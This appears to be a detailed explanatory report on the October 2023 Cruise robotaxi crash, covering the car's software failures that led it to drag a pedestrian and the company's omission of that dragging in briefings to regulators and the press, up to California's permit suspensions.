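# Cruise's failure to tell regulators that its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023

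## What happened in the crash, and why did the car move again?

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which ran over her moments later. The robotaxi stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise staff did not mention the dragging when they briefed state and federal regulators the next day. Within weeks, California suspended the company's driverless permits.

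Much of what the public knows about that night comes from the reports of two investigations, which Cruise (2024) filed with one of its regulators. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and its owner General Motors, investigated what the company had told officials, and the engineering firm Exponent, working for Cruise, investigated the car.

Cruise began in San Francisco in 2013. General Motors bought it in 2016 and held about 79 percent of it, though Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise ran largely on its own. Driverless rides in the city started in September 2021. Quinn Emanuel dates the first paid rides to June 2022, while *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024) dates them to February of that year. One former employee told Mathews that the cars had not been ready, while another said that Cruise had tested them thoroughly. By 2023 Cruise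 and its rival Waymo had hundreds of robotaxis in San Francisco, and the city was complaining about cars that froze and blocked traffic or got in the way of fire crews.

Three agencies had authority over the service:

- California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued the permits to test and deploy driverless cars, and acted as the state's safety regulator for them.
- The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licensed companies to carry passengers, and so decided whether Cruise could charge fares.
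- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulated the safety of the vehicles themselves, for the whole country.

San Francisco officials had no regulatory power over robotaxis. NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. One reason a crash must be reported is that someone was taken to hospital. Waymo gave that reason for reporting a collision in Miami Beach in July 2026, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

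In August 2023 the CPUC gave Cruise and Waymo wider permission to charge for rides. A week later a Cruise car failed to yield to a fire truck with its lights and siren on, and the DMV limited how many cars Cruise could run. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this "a sort of probation" in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). Cruise was still planning to expand to other cities when the crash happened.

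### The crash, second by second

At 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi, an electric hatchback with nobody inside, was waiting at a red light at Market and 5th Streets. A Nissan Sentra with a human driver was in the lane to its left. After the light turned green and both cars pulled away, a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The video shows her waving, possibly at that traffic, and she does not appear to have looked toward the Nissan.

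Exponent reconstructed the rest from the robotaxi's cameras and recorded data. It measured time in seconds from the moment the robotaxi touched the pedestrian, so negative times are before contact. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) read the first two speeds below off Exponent's graph.

| Time (seconds) | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
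| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph, without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
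| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Until the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi's software tracked both of them correctly. By −4.8 seconds it was predicting paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But it compared those paths only with the robotaxi's own planned route, and its planning did not allow for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other.

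The Nissan carried her on its hood and roof for about 1.7 seconds, veering left over the center line and then back to the right. During that time the robotaxi's tracking of her became intermittent. The software last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before contact. The robotaxi braked because its sensors registered "occupied space" ahead, a cruder signal that Cruise had programmed it to treat as a possible person.

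The Nissan's driver fled. San Francisco police found that driver "most at fault" and also cited the pedestrian for a violation. Exponent gives conflicting times for when the Nissan braked. According to its summary, the brake lights came on 0.1 seconds after the Nissan struck her, but according to its detailed account, they came on 0.1 seconds after she came off the car. The discrepancy does not affect the robotaxi's timeline.

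### Could the robotaxi have avoided hitting her?

Exponent calculated that, given the lag in its brake system, the robotaxi had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to stop short of the pedestrian. She landed in the lane, 21.5 feet ahead, at that same moment, so a car that waited for her to appear there had no time to react. The robotaxi commanded braking about half a second later, which slowed it by only 0.5 mph before impact. Exponent accepts that braking within that half-second might have made the impact less severe, but did not calculate by how much.

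A human driver could have started reacting earlier, when the Nissan hit her. Based on published studies, Exponent estimates that a driver would need 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to notice and respond to an unexpected hazard at night, plus 1.1 to 1.2 seconds of braking. The total, 3.1 to 4.2 seconds, is more than the 2.9 seconds available, so the firm concludes that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

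The comparison slightly underestimates the human driver. The driver needed to start braking by Exponent's deadline of −0.78 seconds, which is 2.1 seconds after the Nissan's impact, but did not need to finish stopping within 2.9 seconds, because a braking car covers less ground each second than one that keeps its speed. A driver at the quick end of the range would just have managed this, but most would not. Exponent's conclusion about the typical driver therefore still holds, though by a smaller margin than its sum implies.

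But 2.1 seconds is a long time for a computer. Exponent nevertheless writes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with the firm's own deadline. The published version leaves out several pages of the analysis behind this conclusion.

Koopman disagrees with Exponent mainly about when to start measuring the robotaxi's response time. While the woman was in the robotaxi's own lane, the car more than doubled its speed because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California's vehicle code tells drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down "or take any other action" needed to keep the person safe. Koopman calls the acceleration a potential violation, which seems appropriate because the wording is open to interpretation. He also makes an engineering argument that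 doesn't depend on the law. A slower car would have had more time to respond when she came back into its lane, and a person stranded in front of a moving Nissan was already a reason for caution. She stopped in front of the Nissan 4.7 seconds before the robotaxi reached her, which is longer than even the slowest reaction and braking time in Exponent's range.

He also objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. When the car speeds up toward a pedestrian, Exponent treats it as a capable machine with good reason to expect a clear road. When the car fails to foresee the Nissan's collision or loses track of the victim, Exponent points to the limits of the technology. When the car brakes late, Exponent compares it with a human driver who would have been even slower. The objection is reasonable because, according to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's mission was to make cars that were "better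 than human".

In their first analysis, Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman argues that a person being hit by one car and thrown into another lane is quite foreseeable. The Miami Beach crash of 2026 was somewhat similar. A human-driven car struck a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a Waymo robotaxi. According to Waymo's account in The Machine Record, the robotaxi had slowed to a stop after the other car pulled out and was stationary when the bicycle hit it.

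### Why the car drove on

Exponent applies the same human standard to the seconds after the impact and reaches the opposite conclusion. An alert driver would have known that the car had struck something, and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". The hit-and-run driver caused the woman to end up in front of the robotaxi, but the dragging had a separate cause.

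Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car followed its programming but acted on wrong information. After a collision, the software estimated what the car had hit and on which side. Its failure to recognize a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because it treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable person. The side mattered a great deal, and to determine it the software used its record of where nearby objects had been just before the impact. The woman was by then so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and registered a side impact.

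The side impact triggered a milder response that Cruise called an "outermost lane stop", in which the car was to pull over, out of active traffic. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The pullover was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the low-risk state, usually a safe stop, that a self-driving car must reach when it cannot continue normally. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the engineering standard that defines the term requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

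Even if the crash had been a side impact, as the robotaxi's software wrongly classified it, the car would not have needed to move. It was already in the outermost traffic lane, with only a bike lane between it and the curb. But its digital map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop, and the car set off about a twentieth of a second after halting. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. If its account is right, a correct map might have been enough to keep the car still.

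The software never detected that the car was dragging someone. Her feet and lower legs were in view of the left side camera the whole time, and the system briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. The car stopped because her body was resisting its motion. Traction control, which limits wheel slip, came on 3.8 seconds after the first contact. The left rear wheel's rotation gradually diverged from that of the other three, and at 5.8 seconds the software classified the mismatch as a vehicle fault and ended the maneuver. Exponent describes the result as an "immediate stop", but the car took another three seconds to stop, with its left rear tire on her legs. Koopman notes that Cruise's definition of this fault state uses the phrase "gradually slowing to a stop". If the software had not registered a fault, the maneuver could have continued for up to 100 feet.

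Koopman's larger criticism is of the rule that let the car move again without anyone's approval, even though it had just braked for and hit something its programming presumed to be a person. Cruise later changed the software through a recall. Koopman suspects that public anger over blocked lanes pushed Cruise toward quick pullovers, but the published investigations do not confirm this. Exponent did not examine the question because its assignment did not include a review of Cruise's safety systems and culture. Koopman relies on the same redacted material and has no separate data from the car, so he and Exponent agree on most of the physical facts. They differ over how much the design should have anticipated.

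Koopman argues that the car should have waited for human help before moving again. Cruise had contractors at a remote center in Arizona who could advise a car that asked for help, but they did not steer the cars or watch their driving continuously. The robotaxi asked for help, and the center connected within five seconds of the impact. Mathews reports that the car had already begun to pull over by the time a three-second video reached the operators' screens. Koopman argues that a safety driver in the car would probably have prevented the dragging.

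It is less certain how much protection a remote operator would have given. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, criticizes remote operation in general, and the summary of her interview in the Center for Auto Safety's *Missy Cummings* calls it "laughable." Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagines an operator in Arizona who tells the waiting car it may pull over, and then misses the sights and sounds of a person underneath it. On October 2 no operator faced that decision, because the car was moving before anyone could answer.

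## What did Cruise know on October 3, and what did it tell officials?

Cruise staff took about six hours to work out that the car had dragged the woman. By the time Cruise briefed officials later that morning, more than 100 of its staff had heard about the dragging. The most detailed account of that day is the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise made public in January 2024. The law firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It did not interview any officials, so its description of each briefing relies on Cruise's people and their notes.

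### How the news spread inside Cruise

A contractor Cruise sent to the scene saw blood and pieces of skin on the road, two to three car lengths from where the car had come to rest. He told Quinn Emanuel that he had some understanding of the dragging. He took more than 100 photos and videos, but followed instructions to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead of posting them to the usual Slack channel. He believes the instructions were meant to protect the woman's privacy. The images were in an internal database by 2:23 a.m., and more than 100 employees opened it from 5:11 a.m. onward. Cruise could not determine who had viewed which files.

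Others may have known about the dragging too. More than a week later, one remote operator in Arizona told a Cruise interviewer that "you could see and hear the bumps," and another said that the car "was already pulling over." Neither spoke to Quinn Emanuel, which learned of them only after Cruise had made mass layoffs. Another operator who was on shift that night told Mathews that nobody at Cruise had asked for their account. Apart from the contractor's images, Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that anyone at Cruise knew of the dragging on October 2, but it did not interview some of the people best placed to know.

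At 3:45 a.m., Cruise's director of systems integrity wrote in the "War Room," the 77-member Slack channel for the crash, that the car had stopped and then driven forward another one or two car lengths. He had studied data that the car had sent to the Arizona center. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved, and he replied, "I believe so."

More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6:00 a.m., where the director brought up the movement again. At 6:25 the chief operating officer, Gil West, passed the news to six other senior leaders, including Kyle Vogt, Cruise's cofounder and chief executive. Vogt asked in reply whether Cruise should simulate what one of its cars would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought could be "quite powerful." At 6:28 a link to the Full Video appeared in the War Room. The recording had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but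 Cruise's system alerted staff only after uploading all of the car's data.

Senior leaders met at 6:45 a.m. and talked about the dragging. "We knew the vehicle came to a stop, then accelerated again," one participant told Quinn Emanuel.

No one made sure that everyone briefing officials had the same facts, and some of the briefers say they had not heard about the dragging at first. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, says he learned of it around noon. The vice president of global government affairs says she did not know before the first briefing, although Cruise's records list her as attending the 6:00 a.m. meeting. Her superior, David Estrada, does not appear to have attended either early meeting, but he belonged to the Slack channel where the director had posted his message.

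At 12:40 p.m. engineers showed the senior leaders a chart of the car's movements and told them the car had dragged the pedestrian. Vogt reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped when it did. The safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and West decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet.

### The fight over who caused the crash

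Executives had spent the night focused on the first news stories, which blamed the robotaxi for the crash and did not mention the Nissan. The fire department added to that impression with a statement that rescuers had found a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle, which also left out the other car. In a filing to the CPUC, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2024) reported that the fire department rejects any inference that its public reports on the rescue were inaccurate.

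Cruise had video of the Nissan hitting the woman within minutes, so its staff knew the stories were wrong. They later counted 165 pieces of press coverage and more than 2,500 social media mentions, the biggest spike any incident had caused the company. The coverage came as Cruise wanted to expand in San Francisco, and its executives were due to meet the DMV's director that same day to discuss a larger fleet. Shortly before midnight, Estrada complained about the reluctance to release "an exonerating video." The vice president of global government affairs replied that Cruise was "under siege" and "drowning."

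Cruise had a legitimate reason to correct the record, because another driver had hit the woman first and fled. But this task dominated the War Room, which was also supposed to establish what had happened, and it shaped what officials heard. The government affairs team wrote its first summary for officials at 12:24 a.m., when nobody on the team knew of the dragging, and ended it with the robotaxi hitting the pedestrian. Later summaries ended at the same point even after the known facts had changed. Cruise had complained that the fire department's statement was true but left out something essential, and regulators soon had the same complaint about Cruise.

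The preoccupation with blame also explains why so many versions of the video existed by morning.

| Length | What it shows | Where it came from | What Cruise did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 seconds | The Nissan hits the pedestrian and throws her into the robotaxi's path, and the robotaxi hits her | The car sent it automatically on the night of the crash | Gave police a copy at the scene, and cut the three shorter or slower versions from it |
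| 21 seconds (the Media Video) | The same events at a slower speed, stopping at or just before the robotaxi's impact | Cruise staff made it at 10:04 p.m. | Showed it to reporters by screen-sharing |
| 4 seconds | One camera's view of the Nissan hitting her, without the robotaxi | Vogt cut it himself at 1:06 a.m. | No evidence that anyone outside Cruise saw it |
| 12 seconds | The Nissan's impact and the pedestrian landing in front of the robotaxi | The vice president of global government affairs asked for it after conferring with Estrada, and the director of systems integrity made it by 3:21 a.m. | Linked it in the agenda for the DMV meeting, but probably never showed it |
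| 45 seconds (the Full Video) | Everything, including the dragging | The car recorded it, and staff received the link at 6:28 a.m. | Played it, or tried to, in the video briefings on October 3 |

Executives asked for the 4-second and 12-second clips before the 3:45 a.m. message, so they cannot have meant the cuts to hide the dragging, even though both clips stop before the robotaxi touches the woman. Interviewees said Vogt also wanted to spare viewers the sight of her injuries. On the government affairs team, the vice president and the senior director of federal affairs both opposed the short clips and argued for showing regulators the 14-second video, then the most complete one available.

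### The briefings, in order

For the video briefings, Cruise staff followed their usual routine. One of them would summarize the crash, the director of systems integrity would play the Full Video, and the team would wait for questions. Interviewees described this approach as "the video speaks for itself." It relied on viewers to notice the dragging in a video that has no sound and shows nine camera views at once. According to Quinn Emanuel, the dragging appears in one of them.

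Cruise spoke first with the Mayor's Office. The director and the vice president of global government affairs showed the video twice to the mayor's transportation adviser over a poor internet connection. The adviser reacted visibly when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. According to the vice president, the adviser noticed the car moving again but did not ask about it. The vice president says she first noticed the movement then too. She did not ask her colleague why the car had moved because, she later explained, she had more calls to make. The director, who had reported the movement to the company hours earlier, did not mention it.

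Cruise prepared more carefully for NHTSA. In an early email, the agency listed topics to cover, including how the car had behaved "following impact" and whether the car or a remote operator could tell that someone was trapped underneath. Six Cruise employees met at 9:05 a.m. to plan their answers. According to one employee's notes, a deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly" and said that Cruise would need to explain it. In case NHTSA asked why the car had moved after stopping, the team drafted a reply for the director saying that the car had detected a collision and was designed to pull out of the lane. They also prepared to say that Cruise had "not identified a fault" in the car's response. They discussed where to end the video and chose the full version so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball."

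The call with six NHTSA officials began at 10:30 a.m. According to notes from the planning session, the director was supposed to walk the officials through the video, but he gave only a general overview of the crash. He played the video two or three times from his home computer, and it kept freezing or going blank. At least two participants recall that during one showing he paused it just after the impact to take questions and did not resume it. The employees Quinn Emanuel interviewed agree that NHTSA did not see the whole video clearly. None of the six Cruise employees on the call told the officials that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

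Part of the conversation may have made matters worse. An official asked whether the remote operators could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and then whether the sensors could. The director answered yes both times. The second answer was at best half right. The cameras had her legs in view, but Exponent later found that the software never identified her there. Someone then said that nobody would want the car to move while a person was trapped under it, though participants disagree about whether the director or an official said this first. Quinn Emanuel thinks the remark probably referred to keeping the car still while firefighters worked, which fits the context. But an official who had not seen the end of the video could easily have concluded that the car had never moved with her under it.

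Cruise's team knew that NHTSA had not seen the car move again. After the call, they marked the prepared question about that movement "[Not discussed]," and a company lawyer who had been on the call told a colleague that the video had cut out before it. He expected NHTSA to have questions once it received the file. Cruise uploaded the Full Video at 1:40 p.m., using a link that the agency had sent as the call was ending. NHTSA later confirmed in a consent order, a settlement in which Cruise accepted a penalty without a trial, that it had the footage before Cruise filed its first written report. That report also left out the dragging.

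Although NHTSA had asked by email before the meeting what the car did after the impact, the senior director of federal affairs later defended the briefing on the grounds that the agency could have asked questions.

Estrada gave the DMV its first detailed summary in an email to the agency's director at 8:28 a.m. The email did not mention the dragging. Vice's *Cruise Exec Omitted Pedestrian Dragging In Summary of Self-Driving Car Incident* later presented the email as "concrete evidence" that Cruise had initially misled the DMV. The email proves the omission but does not show whether Estrada had read the messages about the dragging by then.

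Starting at 11:05 a.m., six employees spent 20 minutes preparing for the DMV meeting. They wrote answers to 11 likely questions but did not discuss the dragging, even though two of them, the deputy general counsel and the director of systems integrity, had just gone over it for NHTSA. Bleich and Estrada, who were about to meet the DMV's director in person, did not attend.

Eight officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol joined the 11:30 a.m. meeting remotely. The director of systems integrity played a video more than once because a DMV official wanted to understand the pedestrian's behavior. Cruise staff recall connection problems in this meeting too. All but one of the Cruise participants who described the video said it was the Full Video, while the DMV maintains that the footage ended when the car first stopped. It is undisputed that nobody from Cruise told the officials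 that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Two participants recall that the director mentioned a "minimal risk condition," though the meeting notes do not contain the phrase. A specialist might have inferred from it that the car had tried to pull over, but not that there was a person underneath.

At 12:13 p.m., minutes after the meeting ended, the deputy general counsel wrote to the vice president of global government affairs that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved." So at least two of the people running the briefings had written notice of the problem while there was still time to correct it that day.

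About 15 minutes later, a government affairs manager called an analyst at the CPUC. He had taken notes at the DMV meeting and was working from approved talking points that did not include the dragging. Accounts of what else he said differ. He told Quinn Emanuel that he offered to play the Full Video and warned that it was hard to watch, but that the analyst declined and asked instead whether the car had been carrying a passenger. In a sworn *Declaration in Support of Order to Show Cause* (2023), the analyst stated that the manager neither showed nor offered any video, and said that the car had "immediately stopped" and contacted remote assistance.

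Quinn Emanuel found some support for the manager in Cruise's internal messages. On October 10, before the dispute arose, the vice president of global government affairs wrote that Cruise had offered to share the video. Her message makes it less likely that the manager invented the offer later to protect himself. But it is weak independent evidence, because she was not on the call as far as the report shows, and two weeks later she asked the manager whether Cruise had shared the video with the CPUC and said she did not remember. The analyst's declaration, signed five weeks after the call, also depends on memory.

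The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) treats leaving out an essential fact as potentially misleading in itself, whether or not the company intended to mislead. Both sides agree that the manager left it out, so the commission's case did not depend on the offer.

### The one time the video worked

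Cruise's last briefing, at 3:30 p.m., was for the city's transport agency, police and fire department. Senior members of the government affairs team had feared that the transport agency, a frequent critic, would leak the video to the press, and Estrada wrote that one of its officials was "only capable of looking for fault on us." Others on the team argued for showing the full recording, though they had not yet watched it. Cruise held no preparatory meeting, and the dragging was not on the agenda.

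This time the video played without interruption. A fire official immediately asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and wanted to see the video again. The director played it as many as half a dozen times. When an official asked whether the car was moving "with the woman underneath it," Cruise's team said yes and explained that it had been trying to pull over.

Two of the four Cruise employees at the meeting were seeing the video for the first time. Their colleagues had attended the earlier briefings without telling them that the car started moving again. One of the two described seeing that moment as a "jolt of lightning." The other thought, "what the hell, why is the car moving again."

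This meeting is the best available test of Cruise's approach. People who had a clear view of the whole recording noticed the movement and asked about it at once, so when the NHTSA and DMV officials did not ask, they most likely had not seen it. Some Cruise interviewees suggested that DMV officials had looked away in shock. One or two people might have, but that is harder to believe of a whole group that had asked for a replay.

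Cruise employees also cite the 3:30 p.m. meeting as evidence of good faith, saying they showed everything and answered truthfully. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency objects to this, and says the Quinn Emanuel and Exponent reports are not accurate or complete. The employees' answers were candid, but they gave them only after officials had discovered the car's movement themselves.

Senior leaders never brought the briefing teams together to compare what each audience had seen and asked. At 6:05 p.m. a small group from the crisis team held its last meeting and learned that leadership was closing the War Room. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that anyone there asked whether the regulators knew about the dragging. One employee told Mathews that people were "livid" at the decision to close the War Room so soon.

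### What Cruise told reporters

Cruise's communications staff issued a press statement at 12:53 a.m. that did not mention the dragging, because they did not yet know about it. They had also drafted points to give reporters on background, including that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian." The car did stop, but it then drove on, so Quinn Emanuel calls this description inaccurate. Readers would have understood it to mean that the car stayed where it was.

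At the 6:45 a.m. leadership meeting, Vogt and others, including the vice president of communications, discussed whether to correct the statement and decided to keep it. One participant said that they feared losing credibility by editing a published statement. The vice president also wanted to avoid another round of news stories, and later wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press." An employee summed up the leaders' position as "not sharing unless we're backed into a corner."

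So well into the afternoon, the communications team kept showing reporters the Media Video, which ends before the dragging. CBS News' *Cruise defends safety record after woman pinned under self-driving taxi* describes footage from the car in which the sedan hits the woman and launches her into the robotaxi's path. The team also kept telling reporters, including those at CNBC, Forbes and Engadget, that the car had come to a complete stop. Deliso (2023) attributed this claim to Cruise in *Woman gets pinned under driverless car after being hit by other vehicle*, an ABC News report published that morning, about three hours after the leadership meeting.

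A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) calls this the "undeniably egregious part" and argues that at some point Cruise began to mislead the public intentionally. The evidence for that is strong. A bad connection and poor coordination played a part in the briefings, but the leaders here knew about the dragging, considered disclosing it and decided against it. Quinn Emanuel attributes the decision to a "myopic focus" on correcting the early stories, which explains the motive but does not make the omission accidental. When Cruise published the firm's findings, it apologized for "breaching the trust of our regulators, the media, and the public."

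The "complete stop" line stayed in the talking points until October 13. That day, a communications employee who was about to send it to another reporter checked with the legal department, and a lawyer replied, "I don't think we can say this."

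## How did the dragging come to light, and how did California respond?

The public learned of the dragging on October 6, four days after the crash, from a Forbes article quoting Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. He had spoken to the reporter on October 4, the day after the city's transport, police and fire officials watched the Full Video. One of them may have told him about the dragging, but Quinn Emanuel did not trace his source.

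Before publishing, the reporter had asked to see the video in person because Peskin's account contradicted Cruise's "complete stop" statement to Forbes. Cruise decided not to respond, fearing another round of news stories. Its new position was that it no longer shared video with the media and had nothing to add to its original statement. Mathews recounts that Peskin accused the company in the article of "telling a half truth."

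The California DMV learned that the car had moved again only "via discussion with another government agency," according to its *Order of Suspension* (2023). The DMV did not name the agency or give a date. NHTSA had held the Full Video since the afternoon of October 3, and three city agencies had watched it that day. The CPUC is a less likely source, because it says its staff learned from the DMV on October 11 that the DMV was trying to get a longer video.

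On October 10 the DMV wrote to Cruise asking for a full video by midnight. It wanted all nine camera views, from a minute before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian until police told the remote operator to disable the car. Cruise's lawyers and government affairs staff debated what to hand over and let the deadline pass. When the request came up at a meeting the next day, they "did not commit to anything," according to an employee's message. The DMV sent a link for uploading the file, and Cruise replied that it wanted to show officials the video first.

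On October 13, Cruise showed California officials a different recording. The director of systems integrity had put together nine minutes of footage from six cameras but left out the low front views, which showed the impact and the pullover most clearly. The woman's legs were visible only from one side. Cruise staff had told each other beforehand that, for technical reasons, the longer video would not look like the 45-second one. The recording did not conceal the movement, since it included the pullover, but it was a poor choice for officials who already suspected that they had missed something. One said it felt as if Cruise had skipped part of the footage. The officials insisted on the nine-camera version, and Cruise uploaded the Full Video at 12:19 p.m. that day.

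Three days later, at a meeting called to discuss other matters, a DMV official told Cruise that it had misled the department. A California Highway Patrol official said that Cruise had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer such information. Cruise's vice president of global government affairs replied that the company had shown them the Full Video on October 3. By that evening she believed she had repaired the relationship, and she soon left on a work trip to Tokyo with Vogt.

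### What did the DMV see on October 3?

The DMV stated in its order that the footage shown to its officials "ended with the AV's initial stop." But it wrote the order three weeks after they watched the video, and Vogt recalls the department's director making a weaker claim on the morning of the suspension, that the officials did not remember seeing the Full Video. They may have watched a shorter file, a recording that froze, or a complete video whose last seconds they missed.

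If Cruise did play a shorter file, it was most likely the 14-second video, because the 4-second and 12-second clips end too early to match the DMV's description.

The Cruise attendees who remember the Full Video being played had an interest in saying so, and one colleague agreed with the DMV, but the plans made that morning support their account. Estrada had proposed showing the DMV a short clip and then the Full Video, Bleich had agreed, and the team that prepared the meeting settled on the Full Video alone. These plans are good evidence of what Cruise intended to play, but not of what appeared on the officials' screens.

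Bleich sat with the DMV's director while the video was shown, but says he mostly watched the department's reaction and left without knowing about the dragging. If so, a senior lawyer could sit through the presentation and miss its most important fact, whichever video file was playing.

There is better evidence that the connection was faulty. At noon on October 3, before anyone had complained, the director of systems integrity apologized to a colleague for "the bandwidth issues." Nobody recorded which part of the video the officials lost. During the October 16 meeting, one Cruise employee reminded another of the technical difficulties, and the colleague, also recalling events from almost two weeks earlier, replied that they had not affected the last part.

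Cruise's security analysts then examined the presenter's computer and confirmed that he had the 45-second file, along with other versions, and that he had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes. They could not tell which version he had played, or whether he had played it to the end. He pointed out that the Full Video was the only file in his media player's history. But he had presented it to other agencies that day, which could explain the entry, and he could not remember whether he had used the media player or a web browser for the DMV. Even a complete log of his computer would not have shown any freezing on the DMV's end.

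According to Cruise attendees, a DMV official objected on October 13 that "this is not the video we saw" and asked for the nine-camera view. The remark suggests that officials had seen the Full Video, or at least its beginning, but this is not conclusive because the 14-second video also combined several camera angles. The DMV's letter of October 10 is stronger evidence that officials already knew about the nine views, because the department wrote it. They could have learned of the views from the October 3 meeting, from the agency that told them about the dragging, or from earlier dealings with Cruise.

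The most direct support for Cruise is a government affairs manager's report to colleagues on the evening of October 16. He wrote that he had told a DMV official that the October 3 video and the uploaded one were the same. By his account, the official believed him but said the department had missed the ending because Cruise had not gone over it in detail. The manager wrote this eight days before the suspension, but it is still one side's report of a private conversation, and the official may have been trying to keep things civil.

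Quinn Emanuel concludes that Cruise probably played the Full Video, or tried to, and that there is a "significant likelihood" that the officials could not see the dragging. This explanation fits the evidence better than either side's simplest account. It would also match what had happened an hour earlier with NHTSA. The firm adds that the dispute is irrelevant because Cruise never told the DMV about the dragging.

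### The suspension of October 24

Cruise got a day's warning on October 23, when a political consultant passed on word from the governor's office that the DMV was "pissed" and was considering revoking the company's permit. Estrada called the DMV's director that day and again the next morning, when Vogt joined in for what he called a "Hail Mary." Vogt asked whether the department really wanted to suspend a permit over a crash that a human driver had started. According to Estrada, Vogt also conceded that Cruise should have paid proper attention to the car's second movement.

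The DMV emailed its decision at 10:28 a.m. Earlier that day, General Motors chief executive Mary Barra had told financial analysts about Cruise's plans to expand.

California issued two suspension orders, one for each of Cruise's driverless permits. Each included a complaint about the car and another about the October 3 meeting.

| | Deployment permit | Driverless testing permit |
|---|---|---|
| What Cruise had to stop | All commercial operation of its autonomous vehicles | All driverless testing on public roads |
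| Complaint about the car | The vehicles are "not safe for the public's operation" | Public safety requires an immediate suspension |
| Complaint about disclosure | Cruise "misrepresented" information about the safety of its technology | Cruise's omission made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public |
| Time allowed to request a hearing | 5 days | 60 days |

Requesting a hearing would not have lifted either suspension. In the testing order, the California DMV (2023) acknowledged that the car in the crash was operating under the other suspended permit, but reasoned that Cruise's test cars might respond just as badly when a pedestrian was involved. Cruise kept a third permit, which let it test with a safety driver.

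The DMV used its most serious word, "misrepresented," only in suspending Cruise's deployment permit. As support, it cited Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover but quoted no false statement, so it treated silence about a known danger as a form of misrepresentation. Quinn Emanuel quotes only the testing order when it sets out the legal basis for the suspension, and that order does not contain the word "misrepresented."

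The DMV's safety complaints would have stood even if Cruise had been candid, so the firm is only partly right to call the suspension a "self-inflicted wound." But the department would have been able to start earlier. Cruise uploaded the Full Video ten days after the first meeting, and the DMV acted eleven days after that. During those three weeks, Cruise was free to keep running driverless cars in the city, and it had not yet recalled the software that caused the dragging.

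The suspension had no fixed end, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). To get its permits back, Cruise had to satisfy the department on several points:

- **The crash:** Cruise had to explain its root cause and analyze whether the car's actions after its first stop posed an unreasonable risk.
- **The fix:** Cruise had to describe what it had changed, including its training and its safety procedures for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and show how it had tested the changes.
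- **Disclosure:** Cruise had to explain in detail why it had not shared complete and unedited data at first, and what it would do differently.
- **Federal material:** Cruise had to hand over everything it had given NHTSA for its investigation.

The CPUC then suspended Cruise's permit to carry members of the public, whether or not they paid (KQED, 2023). San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, told KQED that the DMV's decision vindicated the safety concerns the city had been raising for months.

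### The CPUC's case

Twenty-one minutes after the DMV's email, Vogt published a blog post acknowledging that the car had pulled the woman forward about 20 feet. He also wrote that Cruise had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, "including the full video." The CPUC had received that video only five days earlier, in response to a formal request its enforcement staff made on October 5. Cruise had replied on the last permitted day, as it usually did. Its written answer described the pullover but still did not say the car had dragged anyone.

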